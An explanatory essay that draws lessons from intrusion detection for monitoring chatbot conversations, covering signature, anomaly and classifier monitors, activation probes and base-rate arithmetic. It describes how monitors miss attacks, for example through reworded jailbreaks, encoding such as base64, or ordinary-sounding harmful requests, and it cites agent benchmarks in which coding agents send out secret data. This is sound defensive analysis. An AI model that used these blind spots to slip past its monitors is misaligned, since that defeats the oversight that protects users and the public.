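# Lessons from intrusion detection for monitoring conversations with AI

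## What do intrusion detectors and conversation monitors have in common?

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a computer or network and raises an alarm at signs of attack. Organisations have run these systems since the 1980s alongside defences such as passwords and firewalls, because some attackers get past those defences. Companies that offer conversational AI now face a similar task. They train their models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find ways around the training, so the companies also run conversation monitors, which are separate systems that read the chat model's conversations and flag or block harmful ones. In both settings, hostile events are rare among ordinary ones, and the people responsible for them have reason to make them look ordinary.

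### Four decades of watching computers

A host-based IDS runs on the machine it protects and examines activity there, such as logins, opened files and started programs. A network-based IDS sits on a link, typically between an organisation's internal network and the internet, and examines the packets (the small blocks into which computers divide what they send). CS 161's *Intrusion Detection*, a chapter from a university course on computer security, describes the trade-off between them. One network-based IDS covers every machine behind it, but it has to reassemble messages from packets that arrive out of order, and it cannot read encrypted traffic unless it has the machines' keys. A host-based IDS can read decrypted messages, but it must be installed on every machine. Either kind may look for known attacks (signature detection) or for departures from normal activity (anomaly detection).

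The idea of searching a computer's records for intruders goes back to *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. The customer's mainframes already kept audit trails of who ran which job and opened which file, but these existed mainly for billing, and most went to data-processing staff rather than security officers. Anderson proposed a program that would work out normal ranges for each user's habits, such as the time of day, the length of a job and the amount of data read, and report departures from them. He distinguished three kinds of internal culprit: the masquerader, who uses somebody else's password; the legitimate user, who abuses their own access; and the clandestine user, who has seized control of the machine and can switch off the recording.

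In 1985 the US Navy paid the research institute SRI to build a prototype called the Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES). According to Pearson's *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on the field's early years, IDES was the first system to combine statistics with hand-written rules. Dorothy Denning, who worked on it, published the general model in 1986 and a journal version in 1987. In her model, a program keeps a statistical profile of each user, compares new audit records with the profile and reports whatever deviates too far.

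Researchers then turned from the single machine to the network. Vern Paxson began writing Bro at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 1995, and the laboratory put it into operation the next year, according to the project history of Zeek, as Bro is now called. It monitored the one link that connected several thousand computers to the internet. Paxson's paper *Bro* describes how an "event engine" reassembles the packets and reduces them to events, such as an attempted connection. Scripts written by the site's own staff then determine which events deserve an alarm, so Bro does more than check traffic against a list of attack patterns.

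Snort, a free program of about 100 kilobytes, came much closer to being such a list. One example rule in *Snort* (Roesch, 1999) raises an alarm at any packet that is bound for a mail server and contains five particular bytes of machine code followed by the text "/bin/sh", the name of a program that would let the attacker control the machine. Once somebody had analysed an attack, writing a rule like this took minutes. When exploits for a widely used web server appeared on a public mailing list, Snort users had rules for them within a few hours.

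Large organisations now gather the alarms from many such detectors in a security operations centre, where analysts decide which to investigate. Much of the detection has moved back to the individual machine, where it is called endpoint detection and response. Official guidance has not kept up with these changes. NIST, the US standards agency, never replaced its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). It circulated a revised draft in 2012 but later retired it, saying that the comments it had collected no longer fitted the technology or the threats.

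### How a monitor turns text into an alarm

Many conversation monitors first turn text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "How do I get back into my account?" and "I've forgotten my password" share few words, but a good embedding model (a neural network trained for this purpose) places them near each other and places a recipe for lentil soup far from both. An embedding-based monitor decides from these numbers alone, using either the distances between embeddings or a small classifier.

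Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a monitor that works by distance. They collected 13,811 English jailbreaks, that is, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training forbids, and stored the embedding of each: 1,024 numbers, scaled so that the list, taken as an arrow in space, has length one. When a new message *x* arrives, the monitor computes its embedding *f*(*x*) and then the score

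*s*(*x*) = the largest value of *f*(*x*) · *c*, over all stored jailbreaks *c*.

For two arrows of length one, the product *f*(*x*) · *c* is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows. The score is therefore the message's similarity to the known jailbreak it most resembles. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the monitor blocks the message; otherwise, it passes the message to the chat model. The procedure requires no training. Alanova and colleagues only had to choose the threshold, which they set so that the monitor would flag at most 1% of the harmless messages in a validation set.

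A small classifier, by contrast, learns from labelled examples. In its simplest form, logistic regression, it learns one weight for each number in the embedding, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *f*(*x*) + *b*).

The result serves as an estimated probability that the message is harmful, and a threshold again turns it into a decision. The choice between the two methods can matter less than the quality of the embeddings. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) first adapted an embedding model to move harmful and harmless texts apart, then compared a classifier with plain distances to "prototypes", points that represent typical examples. The classifier was 0.30 percentage points more accurate on two test sets and 1.76 points more accurate on a third.

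A guard model is a language model trained to label messages or conversations as safe or unsafe. It processes the whole text, word by word and in context, without this compression. Guard models vary widely in size; the two that Alanova and colleagues used to check their collection have about 86 million and 4 billion parameters. A provider can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions to do the same job. However, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

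Their own work at Google concerns activation probes, which need less computation. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the chat model's internal numbers as input instead of the text. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages the sums over the text and compares the result with a threshold. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the small classifier above, but the numbers come from the chat model itself. Anyone who has the text can compute an embedding with a separate model, whereas only someone who runs the chat model can get its activations. Collecting them takes almost no extra computation, since the chat model has to compute them anyway. Google has deployed probes of this kind in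 Gemini.

A probe can also work while the model is still writing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that gives a new score after every token, so an alarm can interrupt a reply partway through. In test conversations about hacking, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Both were calibrated to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations. The probe's developers made this comparison themselves, and other groups have found a smaller gap between the two approaches. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a simple probe only approached the robustness of separately trained classifiers.

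### Detection rate, false positive rate and threshold

Percentages like these are calculated from counts of four outcomes. In an invented example, a developer tests a monitor at two thresholds on 1,000 labelled conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| | Total | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless conversations | 900 | 45 | 9 |

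The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, which is 90% at the lower threshold and 70% at the higher. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is 5% (45 of 900) at the lower threshold and 1% (9 of 900) at the higher. Neither rate depends on what share of the conversations are harmful, but the chance that an alarm is correct depends heavily on it.

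The threshold is the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Changing it trades missed attacks against false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which works on embeddings of prompts, missed an attack called DrAttack at its usual threshold of 0.25 but caught it at 0.03. At 0.03, harmless prompts that look only slightly suspicious also raise an alarm.

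Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. CS 161 gives the example of a fire alarm, where a false positive wastes an hour of the fire department's time but a miss lets the house burn down. Anthropic reasons similarly about the classifiers that guard its model Claude Fable 5 against use in cyberattacks. It sets them with a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it accepts that they will block some innocent users.

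### Where the two problems match and where they part

| Intrusion detection | Conversation monitoring |
|---|---|
| Packet or audit record | Message |
| Connection or login session | Conversation |
| Host | Account |
| Exploit | Jailbreak or harmful request |
| Site's security policy | Provider's usage policy |
| Analyst | Reviewer |

The match in the last row is nearly exact: OpenAI (2025), for example, combines real-time classifiers with human review. Hosts and accounts match less closely, because an IDS protects the host, while an account usually belongs to the person under suspicion. They are similar mainly in that evidence collects there and the defender can intervene there. In Anderson's scheme, most people who misuse a chatbot would count as legitimate users, since they have a valid login and their access is not irregular. He thought such users were harder to detect than masqueraders,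 and that no statistical method could detect small abuses, such as printing Snoopy calendars on the company's computer.

Another difference is that an exploit harms the machine that receives it, whereas a harmful request, such as one for help with a poison, could harm someone outside the conversation but not the chat model. Prompt injection is closer to a classical exploit, because an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email and the model follows it as if it came from the user.

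The provider of a chat model has several advantages over the operator of a network sensor. The provider can read the exact plain text that the model receives, while a network sensor may not decode traffic the way its destination does. For example, a sensor that searches for "/etc/passwd", the name of a file that lists a Unix machine's users, will miss that name when it is written in the percent-codes that web addresses allow, even though the web server decodes them. A model may still understand a cipher or a language that its monitor handles badly. The provider also knows which account sent each message, while a network sensor may have only an address that the sender can forge.

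Above all, a chat provider runs the system under attack and can act at once. Bro listened passively, and Paxson's laboratory preferred monitoring to blocking where it could. A chat provider can withhold a reply, cut it off or pass the request to a less dangerous model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier fires, the system passes the user's request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

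Despite these advantages, a conversation monitor has no specification to check messages against, because no document lists the permissible things to say to a chatbot. Network programs follow protocols that have specifications. The version of Bro that Paxson describes analysed six applications, including file transfer and remote login, and for each of them a programmer could look up which commands exist and what a well-formed one looks like. Even a home-made program often has an implicit specification. In an example from CS 161, a program asks for the user's age, so anything but a number is suspect.

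Machine code followed by "/bin/sh" has almost no innocent reason to arrive at a mail server, but the words of a request to a chatbot do not settle whether it is harmful. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a more general contrast between faults in ordinary software, which tend to show explicit symptoms, and attacks on language models, which produce failures that depend on context. In biology, for example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and their questions to a chatbot might have read much like a poisoner's. Legitimate and harmful requests overlap even more in computer security, because professionals break into systems at the owner's request to test them. Anthropic observes that their work differs from a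 crime in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A user can claim both in a message, but a monitor that has only the message cannot check the claim. For the riskiest of these tasks, Anthropic has chosen to block everyone until it has a better way to admit the people it can trust.

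## Should a monitor look for known attacks or for unusual behaviour?

Signature detection starts from a description of past attacks, as in Roesch's Snort rule, while anomaly detection starts from a profile of ordinary use, as in Anderson's 1980 proposal. Builders of intrusion detectors have argued over these strategies ever since, and their argument applies to conversation monitors because an embedding-based monitor can use either strategy.

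### Denning's premise

Anomaly detection rests on a premise from Denning's 1987 paper that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally. A program can therefore find security violations by looking for abnormal use. Somebody guessing passwords, for example, causes an unusual number of failed logins. A masquerader may log in at a strange hour and browse through directories, while the account's real owner would edit files or compile programs. A virus makes the machine rewrite its program files more often than usual.

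One of her statistical tests keeps the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as the number of files a user opens in a session, and reports any value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of all values can lie that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4 that is at most 6.25%, and for a bell curve it is only about 0.006%. This calculation limits the false alarms that normal use can cause. It can't be used to estimate how many attacks the test will catch, because the link between attacks and unusual values is only a premise.

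The main attraction of looking for unusual behaviour is that it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. If a new kind of malicious program makes an office computer send thousands of emails, the computer departs from its usual profile on the first day. But a computer that maintenance staff use for a huge file transfer once a month will also depart from its profile if no transfer took place during the days or weeks when the detector was learning. Networks with many kinds of users produce many false alarms like this. The alarms are also hard to check, because an analyst sees only that some number is high and has to work out why.

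### How far a signature reaches

A signature is precise when its writer has studied an attack and picked a feature that innocent traffic almost never contains. The alarm then identifies the attack, so the analyst knows which machine to inspect and what to look for. However, the signature covers only what its writer put into it. If it blocks an attachment called "invoice.exe", the attacker can get past it by renaming the file "invoice2.exe".

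Signatures can catch some new attacks, although people often say they cannot. For *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official set of rules. The rules should have covered 173 of the attacks, and the other 183 were new to them. Snort detected 54% of the known attacks on average and 17% of the new ones.

Signature-based detection can catch new attacks because attackers reuse parts. Roesch's rule matches code that opens a command shell, so it could also fire when an attacker exploits a newly discovered flaw to deliver the same code. After examining how prone the successful rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, Holm conservatively estimated that Snort detects 8.2% of new attacks. Snort also missed nearly half of the known attacks, even though in theory it had rules for them.

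### Stating what is allowed

A third strategy, specification-based detection, needs neither examples of attacks nor a statistical profile. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, applied it to programs that run with special rights on Unix machines. Such a program may have to change a protected file on behalf of an ordinary user, so a flaw in it can give that user control of the whole machine. Writing down what the program is supposed to do is easier than writing signatures for its flaws, which are subtle and have to be known first. Ko's group at the University of California, Davis, wrote specifications from each program's function and the system's security policy. Their monitor compared the running program's audit trail with the specification and reported every violation. In tests, it detected several known attacks instantly.

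Commercial detectors use the same idea for network protocols. Before a user logs in to a file-transfer server, the protocol permits only a few commands, such as those for supplying a name and password, so a command to delete a file is suspicious only before login. If user names have at most 20 characters, one of 1,000 characters should raise an alarm even if nobody has ever seen that attack. Rare actions that the specification permits raise no alarm, which removes a major source of false alarms in anomaly detection.

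This approach is laborious, because somebody has to write a specification for every program or protocol and revise it when the software changes. Software makers also depart from published standards, so a specification that follows the standard may not describe the program a site runs. The approach also misses attacks made up entirely of permitted actions, such as a flood of valid requests that overwhelms a server.

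A general chatbot has no such specification, but a narrow service comes closer. An airline, for example, can state that its booking assistant handles flights, baggage and refunds. The idea fits best where a model acts through software tools, because those actions have names and arguments that a rule can check. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists two recent systems of this kind. ClawGuard applies rules that the user has confirmed and blocks any tool call whose arguments break them, and AgentSpec is a language for writing constraints on what an AI agent may do. Both closely resemble Ko's monitor, but neither assesses whether a conversation is harmful when the model takes no action.

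### What operators chose

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson pointed out that researchers had been publishing anomaly detectors for more than twenty years, yet the systems in use were almost exclusively signature systems, most of which searched network traffic for characteristic strings of bytes. They attributed this partly to the enormous variety of normal traffic and partly to the serious consequences of errors in security work. An online shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, whereas each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

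Machine learning has since become common in security, but operators have kept their rules. For *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners recruited in 2021 and 2022. The interviewees generally wanted learned tools to run in parallel with rules. They valued these tools for detecting complex, subtle patterns and so missing fewer attacks, but saw false positives as an overwhelming problem. Several also found rules, too, hard to interpret, especially complex ones that somebody else had written, which complicates the standard argument that people can understand signatures. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, and Mink and colleagues do not try to generalise.

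The change is most visible on individual machines. In Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, a survey of security operations centres, 85% of respondents said alerts from endpoint tools mainly trigger their response. According to Dark Reading's *The Beautiful Lies of Machine Learning in Security*, such tools now combine learned models with signatures because each catches malicious software that the other misses. Al Bawaba's *SANS 2025 SOC Survey Exposes Critical Gaps* (2025) adds that 42% use AI or machine-learning tools without adapting them to their own site. Enthusiasm remains limited; in a practitioner survey that the security vendor Stamus Networks summarises, 16% rated such detection tools extremely effective and 13% considered them ineffective.

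Much of this machine learning is not anomaly detection in Denning's sense. A model that predicts whether a file is malicious usually learns from many labelled examples of malicious files, and the interviews by Mink and colleagues focused on tools that classify activity as an attack or as harmless. The imbalance of 2010 has therefore lessened mainly because operators adopted supervised classifiers, which also depend on known attacks. The use of detectors that learn only what is normal has grown less than the spread of machine learning might suggest.

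### One embedding, three kinds of monitor

The same embedding can be used in a soft signature system, an anomaly detector or a supervised classifier, depending on what the monitor compares it with.

The jailbreak monitor of Alanova and colleagues, with its store of known attacks, is a soft signature system. Its score is a cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* of any length is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

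where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a* (always 1 in their monitor). A monitor can equally well use the nearest-neighbour distance,

*d*(*x*) = the smallest value of ‖*f*(*x*) − *c*‖, over all stored embeddings *c*,

where *f*(*x*) is the embedding of the message *x*. For embeddings of length one the two measures always rank stored texts in the same order, since ‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*). A similarity of 0.8, for instance, is the same as a distance of about 0.63.

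This is a signature system because each stored attack works as a rule, but the rule is soft because it also matches similar text. A reworded jailbreak may escape a rule that looks for exact phrases and still be close enough to the stored one to raise an alarm. The monitor can also show a reviewer the stored attack that caused the alarm, so the reviewer can compare the two.

If the store holds harmless messages instead, the same nearest-neighbour formula produces an anomaly detector, and the monitor raises an alarm when the distance is large. Another way to measure distance from normal traffic is to summarise the harmless messages by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is then

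*D*(*x*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ)].

It measures how far a message lies from the centre in units of the usual spread in that direction. With a single number it reduces to |*x* − μ| divided by the standard deviation, which is Denning's test. The threshold has to rise with the number of dimensions, because the average *D*² over the harmless messages equals that number, so in embeddings of 1,024 numbers an ordinary message lies about 32 units from the centre. The developer also has to estimate more than 500,000 separate entries of Σ, which requires a lot of harmless text.

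A supervised classifier learns from both harmful and harmless examples. It assigns a probability to every possible message, including messages unlike any of its training examples.

A two-dimensional example shows where the three methods disagree. Suppose that harmless traffic is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along *x*₁ and 1 along *x*₂, and that the only known attack is at (0, 4). The similarity monitor flags anything within 1.5 of that attack. The anomaly detector flags anything with a Mahalanobis distance above 2.5, which here is √[(*x*₁/3)² + *x*₂²]. The trained classifier gives each point an attack probability of σ(2*x*₂ − 4) and flags those above 0.5, which are the points with *x*₂ > 2.

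| Message | Position | Distance to known attack | Mahalanobis distance | Classifier's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of the known attack | (0, 3) | 1.0, flagged | 3.0, flagged | 0.88, flagged |
| Harmless text in a rare language | (0, −4) | 8.0, passed | 4.0, flagged | 0.000006, passed |
| Harmful request in ordinary wording | (1, 0) | 4.1, passed | 0.33, passed | 0.02, passed |

All three monitors catch the variant. The anomaly detector raises a false alarm on the text in a rare language, giving it the same score as the known attack would get, because both lie four standard deviations from the centre. If the message at (0, −4) had been a new attack, only the anomaly detector would have caught it. The classifier would have passed it as almost certainly harmless, with more confidence than it would pass an ordinary message at the centre, because it treats anything unlike the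 known attacks as harmless (the closed-world assumption).

No sensible setting catches the harmful request at (1, 0). If harmless traffic follows a bell curve in each direction, the anomaly detector's threshold of 2.5 flags about 4.4% of it, and a threshold low enough to catch the request would flag about 95%. The operator could instead add the request to the store of known attacks, but about 27% of harmless messages lie within 1.5 of it and would also trigger alarms. If the embedding places a harmful request among harmless ones, the monitor needs a different embedding or additional information.

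### Rules, stores and classifiers against prompt attacks

Munirathinam maintains prompt-shield, an open-source detector of prompt injection. It was tested on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks that were not used in its design, with its learned and similarity-based components switched off. Using only hand-written text patterns, it detected 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the three benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections, where the planted instruction contains no such telltale words. A Snort rule behaves the same way, working well as long as the attacker uses the expected string.

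Another test set allows a rough comparison between methods. It is the test portion of a collection of human-written prompts from the AI company deepset, and contains 60 injections and 56 legitimate prompts. Munirathinam ran prompt-shield on it, and Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, ran four classifiers based on the same small language model. None of the detectors flagged a legitimate prompt, but they differed widely in how many injections they caught. The counts in the table are calculated from the scores reported in the two studies.

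| Detector | Injections caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| prompt-shield, patterns only | 1 |
| Akhi's own classifier, average of three runs | 13 |
| prompt-shield, patterns and alignment | 14 |
| ProtectAI classifier, version 2 | 22 |
| ProtectAI classifier, version 1 | 25 |
| deepset's own classifier | 59 |

The "alignment" in the third row is a kind of soft signature. It lines up a new prompt with known attacks, using a method from biology for comparing DNA sequences, and gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. However, this softer matching raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

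The classifier in the last row had been trained on other prompts from deepset's collection. On Akhi's synthetic prompts, it caught every attack but flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. Its success on deepset's test is therefore due more to that training than to classifiers being generally better than rules.

In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026), a store of known attacks did better than a filter of keywords and patterns but worse than more elaborate checks. Jaiswal and colleagues sent 74 prompts to each of six small open models behind several defences and counted how many prompts still produced a harmful reply. With the keyword and pattern filter, the rate reached about 42% on one model. With the store, which matched prompts by their similarity to known attacks, it was about 25% to 30% on the larger models. The best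 defence had a second language model examine each finished reply, which cut the rate to zero on two models and to about 9.5% on another. These rates do not translate directly into detection rates, because a model may refuse an attack the filter missed. They also give no comparable count of the harmless prompts each defence blocked, so the order could change if all the defences had to meet the same false positive rate.

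Akhi's experiments show most clearly that a classifier can behave like a signature system. When the test prompts came at random from the training pool, the classifier made no mistakes. When Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of the training data, accuracy fell to 75.5%. The classifier did worst on attacks disguised by an encoding such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. Akhi then added 24 disguised attacks to the training data, 15 encoded and 9 split into pieces, and tested the classifier on encodings it had not been trained on.

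| Encoded prompts judged correctly | Before the 24 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless | 92.0% | 9.3% |

The fix was quick, and it generalised well beyond the encodings in the new examples. But because every encoded example was an attack, the classifier had in effect learned to treat all encoded text as malicious. It is easier to see how broad such a rule is when a person writes it by hand. Akhi proposes adding harmless encoded prompts to the training data to discourage the classifier from relying on the encoding alone.

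### Predictions for each kind of monitor

If similarity stores behave as signature systems did, a store with a small radius should raise few false alarms and catch most rewordings of the attacks it holds. It should also catch the minority of new attacks that reuse old material, as Snort caught some of Holm's new attacks. Its coverage will depend on how quickly people find and add new attacks. Widening the radius will not make up for slow updates, because harmless messages soon fall inside it. The store should work better for jailbreaks, which often contain long, unusual text that attackers copy from one another, than for short harmful questions, which resemble many harmless ones.

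An embedding-based anomaly detector should detect some new kinds of jailbreak before anybody has described them, but it will probably also flag rare languages, odd formats and whatever users start doing after the provider launches a new feature. More seriously, Denning's premise is weaker for conversations. To exploit a flaw in a mail server, an attacker has to send something that mail servers do not normally receive. A jailbreak often has to be strange too, to get around the model's training to refuse. But a person who wants help with a fraud or a poison may ask in ordinary words, and no measure of strangeness will pick that message out. Operators are therefore unlikely to let such a detector block messages on its own, though its alarms may help them find new attacks to add to a store of known ones.

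A supervised classifier should do best on the kinds of attack in its training data and fail unpredictably on others. It will be the easiest of the three to repair after a miss, since a few dozen examples may be enough, but also the easiest to damage during the repair. Each new batch of attacks needs to be matched with harmless examples in the same language and format, and the provider needs to measure the false positive rate again before deploying the new version. If the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed are a guide, providers will keep explicit rules running alongside the classifier.

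## Why are most alarms false when misuse is rare?

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is tiny, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the problem with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is and expecting that chance to be close to 99%.

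### From two rates to alarm precision

Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Let π be the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate. Out of *N* cases, π*N* are harmful and the detector flags *D*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are harmless and it flags *F*(1 − π)*N* of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' theorem:

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*).

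The ratio of correct to false alarms is easier to work with:

correct alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × *D*/*F*.

If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the first factor is 1/9,999, so *D* must be 9,999 times *F* for half the alarms to be right. Because *D* cannot exceed 1, only lowering *F* can improve the results much.

Axelsson applied the formula to a small site with a few dozen workstations. He assumed 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions a day, each appearing in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% are real. But if it catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real.

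He found that the anomaly detectors in published tests had false positive rates at least ten times too high to meet this requirement. The best signature detectors came close, though he doubted that the results would carry over to real networks. He also acknowledged that his intrusion figures were assumptions, but the argument holds for other figures as long as intrusions are rare.

### The same sum for a chat service

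To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chat service handles 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful, and its monitor detects 95% of the harmful ones. The monitor would then raise 950 correct alarms a day.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 950 | 199,980 | 0.47% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |

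Perfect detection would barely raise precision. In the first row, it would add 50 correct alarms and raise precision from 0.47% to 0.50%. The table also favors the monitor by keeping detection at 95% even in the last row.

### Why common test scores hide the problem

Accuracy is useless here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of these conversations correctly. Researchers more often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. They also commonly report the false positive rate at 95% detection. Neither measure depends on the base rate, and both can mostly reflect performance at thresholds that no large service could use.

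In a hypothetical comparison, monitor A scores 90% of harmful conversations above every harmless one but cannot tell the other 10% from harmless ones. Monitor B's detection rate rises steadily as its threshold falls, and reaches 100% when it flags 10% of harmless conversations.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection | 50% | 9.5% |
| Detection rate at 0.01% false positives | 90% | 0.1% |

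On the chat service, with about 1,000 false alarms a day each, A would catch 900 harmful conversations and B would catch one, even though they have the same AUC and B does better in the second row.

Real monitors show milder versions of this. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a guard model and a general model from DeepSeek had almost the same F1 score (a combination of detection rate and precision on the test set) for harmful requests, at 88.8% and 88.5%. When thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the guard model caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%. Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe had the highest AUC of six detectors on a set of single requests about computer security. But all three language models in the comparison beat it when the measure covered only false positive rates below 10%, and even 10% is a thousand times the rate the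 chat service could tolerate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cautions against treating its own AUC figures as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

Small test sets also make it hard to show that a false positive rate is low enough. At the strictest setting that Alfano and colleagues tried, the three language models flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. That result is still consistent with an actual false positive rate as high as 0.12%. At that rate, the chat service would have about 12,000 false alarms a day and a precision of 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless conversations and get no false alarms.

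### Messages, conversations and accounts

All these rates depend on what counts as one case. Axelsson treated ten audit records as one event, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gave one false alarm a day alongside two real intrusions. If the detector judged every record separately at the same rate, it would raise ten false alarms a day, and only two of every twelve incidents the analyst reviewed would be real.

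A monitor's false alarm rate depends on whether the chat provider counts messages, conversations or accounts. If the monitor wrongly flags each harmless message with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 0.1%, the chance is 2% for a conversation of 20 messages and 18% for an account that sends 200 in a week. Real errors cluster, because someone who writes about an odd subject tends to return to it, so the true chance probably rises less than this.

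The base rate also rises with the size of the unit, but it may rise more slowly than the false alarm rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the invented monitor above would have a precision of 8.7% for messages if it detected 95% of the affected ones. Its precision for accounts would be about 0.4%, even if it caught every affected user.

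A provider that acts against accounts should therefore set its alarm threshold for whole accounts, or require more than one alarm before acting. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold for whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. Judging each message alone is also not enough because, as OpenAI points out, signs of risk can be spread across several messages.

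### How rare is harm in practice?

Two recent benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) calculate precision, but the assumed share of harmful cases in both is about 8%. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that sometimes did something unauthorised, such as sending out secret data. A language model acting as judge detected 95.4% of these runs with a false positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of 60% at the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%. A guard made of 847 text patterns detected 86.1% but also flagged 77.8% of the clean runs, so its precision was 8.9%, barely above the base rate.

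*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well monitors can predict, from an agent's innocent-looking early steps, whether it will go on to do something unethical. It illustrates the base-rate problem with a detector that correctly classifies 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless ones. If 8% of cases were harmful, 44% of the detector's alarms would be correct. None of the seven models in the paper's main comparison got at least 70% of its alarms right while missing at most 25% of harmful cases.

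The last column of this table applies the same detection and false positive rates to traffic in which 1 case in 10,000 is harmful.

| Detector | Precision at about 8% | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, StepShield | 60% | 0.17% |
| 847 patterns, StepShield | 8.9% | 0.01% |
| Example detector, PreAct-Bench | 44% | 0.09% |

Even the 60% precision is uncertain, because it depends on a false positive rate estimated from six false alarms in 108 clean runs. The usual 95% interval for that rate gives a precision between about 42% and 77%.

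The evidence for the 8% rate is weak. Felicia and colleagues call their rate conservative, but some of the higher rates they compare it with come from benchmarks built to test agents for unsafe behaviour. *PreAct-Bench* takes its figure from public chat logs and acknowledges that the share of malicious queries is only a proxy for how often agents misbehave.

Providers' own measurements are much lower, though they mostly concern distress rather than misuse. OpenAI estimates the share of messages and of weekly users that show each of three kinds of distress, and all six estimates are between 0.01% and 0.15%. It warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. For example, if 0.01% of messages are harmful and the monitor used to count them has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it will flag about eleven messages for every harmful one.

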